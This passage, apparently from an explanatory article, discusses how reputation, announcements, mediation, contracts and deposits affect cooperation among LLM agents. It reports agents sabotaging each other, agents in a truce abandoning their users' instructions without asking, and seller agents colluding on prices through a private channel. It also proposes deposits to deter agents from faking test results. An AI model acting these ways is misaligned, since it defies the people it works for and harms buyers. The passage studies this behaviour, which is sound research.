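Trustees could announce a division in every version, so the announcement alone can't explain the rise from 17% to 98%. Reputation accounted for most of the increase, and gossip added little. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which may be one reason it did little to expose bad partners.

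The experiment doesn't show how much choosing partners contributed, because Ren and colleagues did not test reputations with fixed links. Agents with RepuNet also wrote assessments of their own reputations, which may have reminded them to behave well.

Partner choice may still explain part of the difference from *CoopEval*, where the experimenters assigned partners at random. An agent that can leave a defector doesn't have to defect to punish it, so the agent is less likely to damage its own record. But the studies also used different models and instructions, and Ren and colleagues gave some agents prosocial personalities.

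### Where announcements help these mechanisms

Announcements could help agents start cooperating in repeated games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, even when they would play later rounds with the same partners.

Announcements may be even more useful with reputation, because they address uncertainty about what other players intend. In *CoopEval*, 58% of the models' explanations under reputation mentioned this uncertainty.

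Mediation and contracts already rely on non-binding messages, because agents have to propose terms before anything binds them. In *CoopEval*, agents unanimously approved at least one proposal in 70–90% of cases, except in one dilemma under each mechanism. Talk helped the agents find terms they could all accept, which the mediator or contract then made binding.

Some recent models keep agreements without any of these mechanisms. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages. Early on, agents often sabotaged each other. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest, and the losers accepted the result even though this meant abandoning their users' instructions. This is encouraging for cooperation between agents, but an owner may not want an agent to concede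 without asking.

Cooperation between agents can also harm other people. In an Anthropic experiment, agents competing as sellers used a private channel to agree on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices after the experimenters removed all direct communication. A marketplace that lets purchasing agents discuss supplier tests would therefore have reason to stop sellers' agents from discussing prices, though this alone might not prevent collusion.

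In the marketplace, a deposit could make promises between strangers credible. Suppose an agent must pay a deposit when it promises a test and loses it if caught making up the result. If the marketplace detects half of all made-up results once the parts arrive, and making one up saves $1, a deposit of more than $2 removes the gain from lying. Agents can then run tests for partners that have promised one and refuse those that haven't, without needing fixed neighbours or a cost of reasoning.
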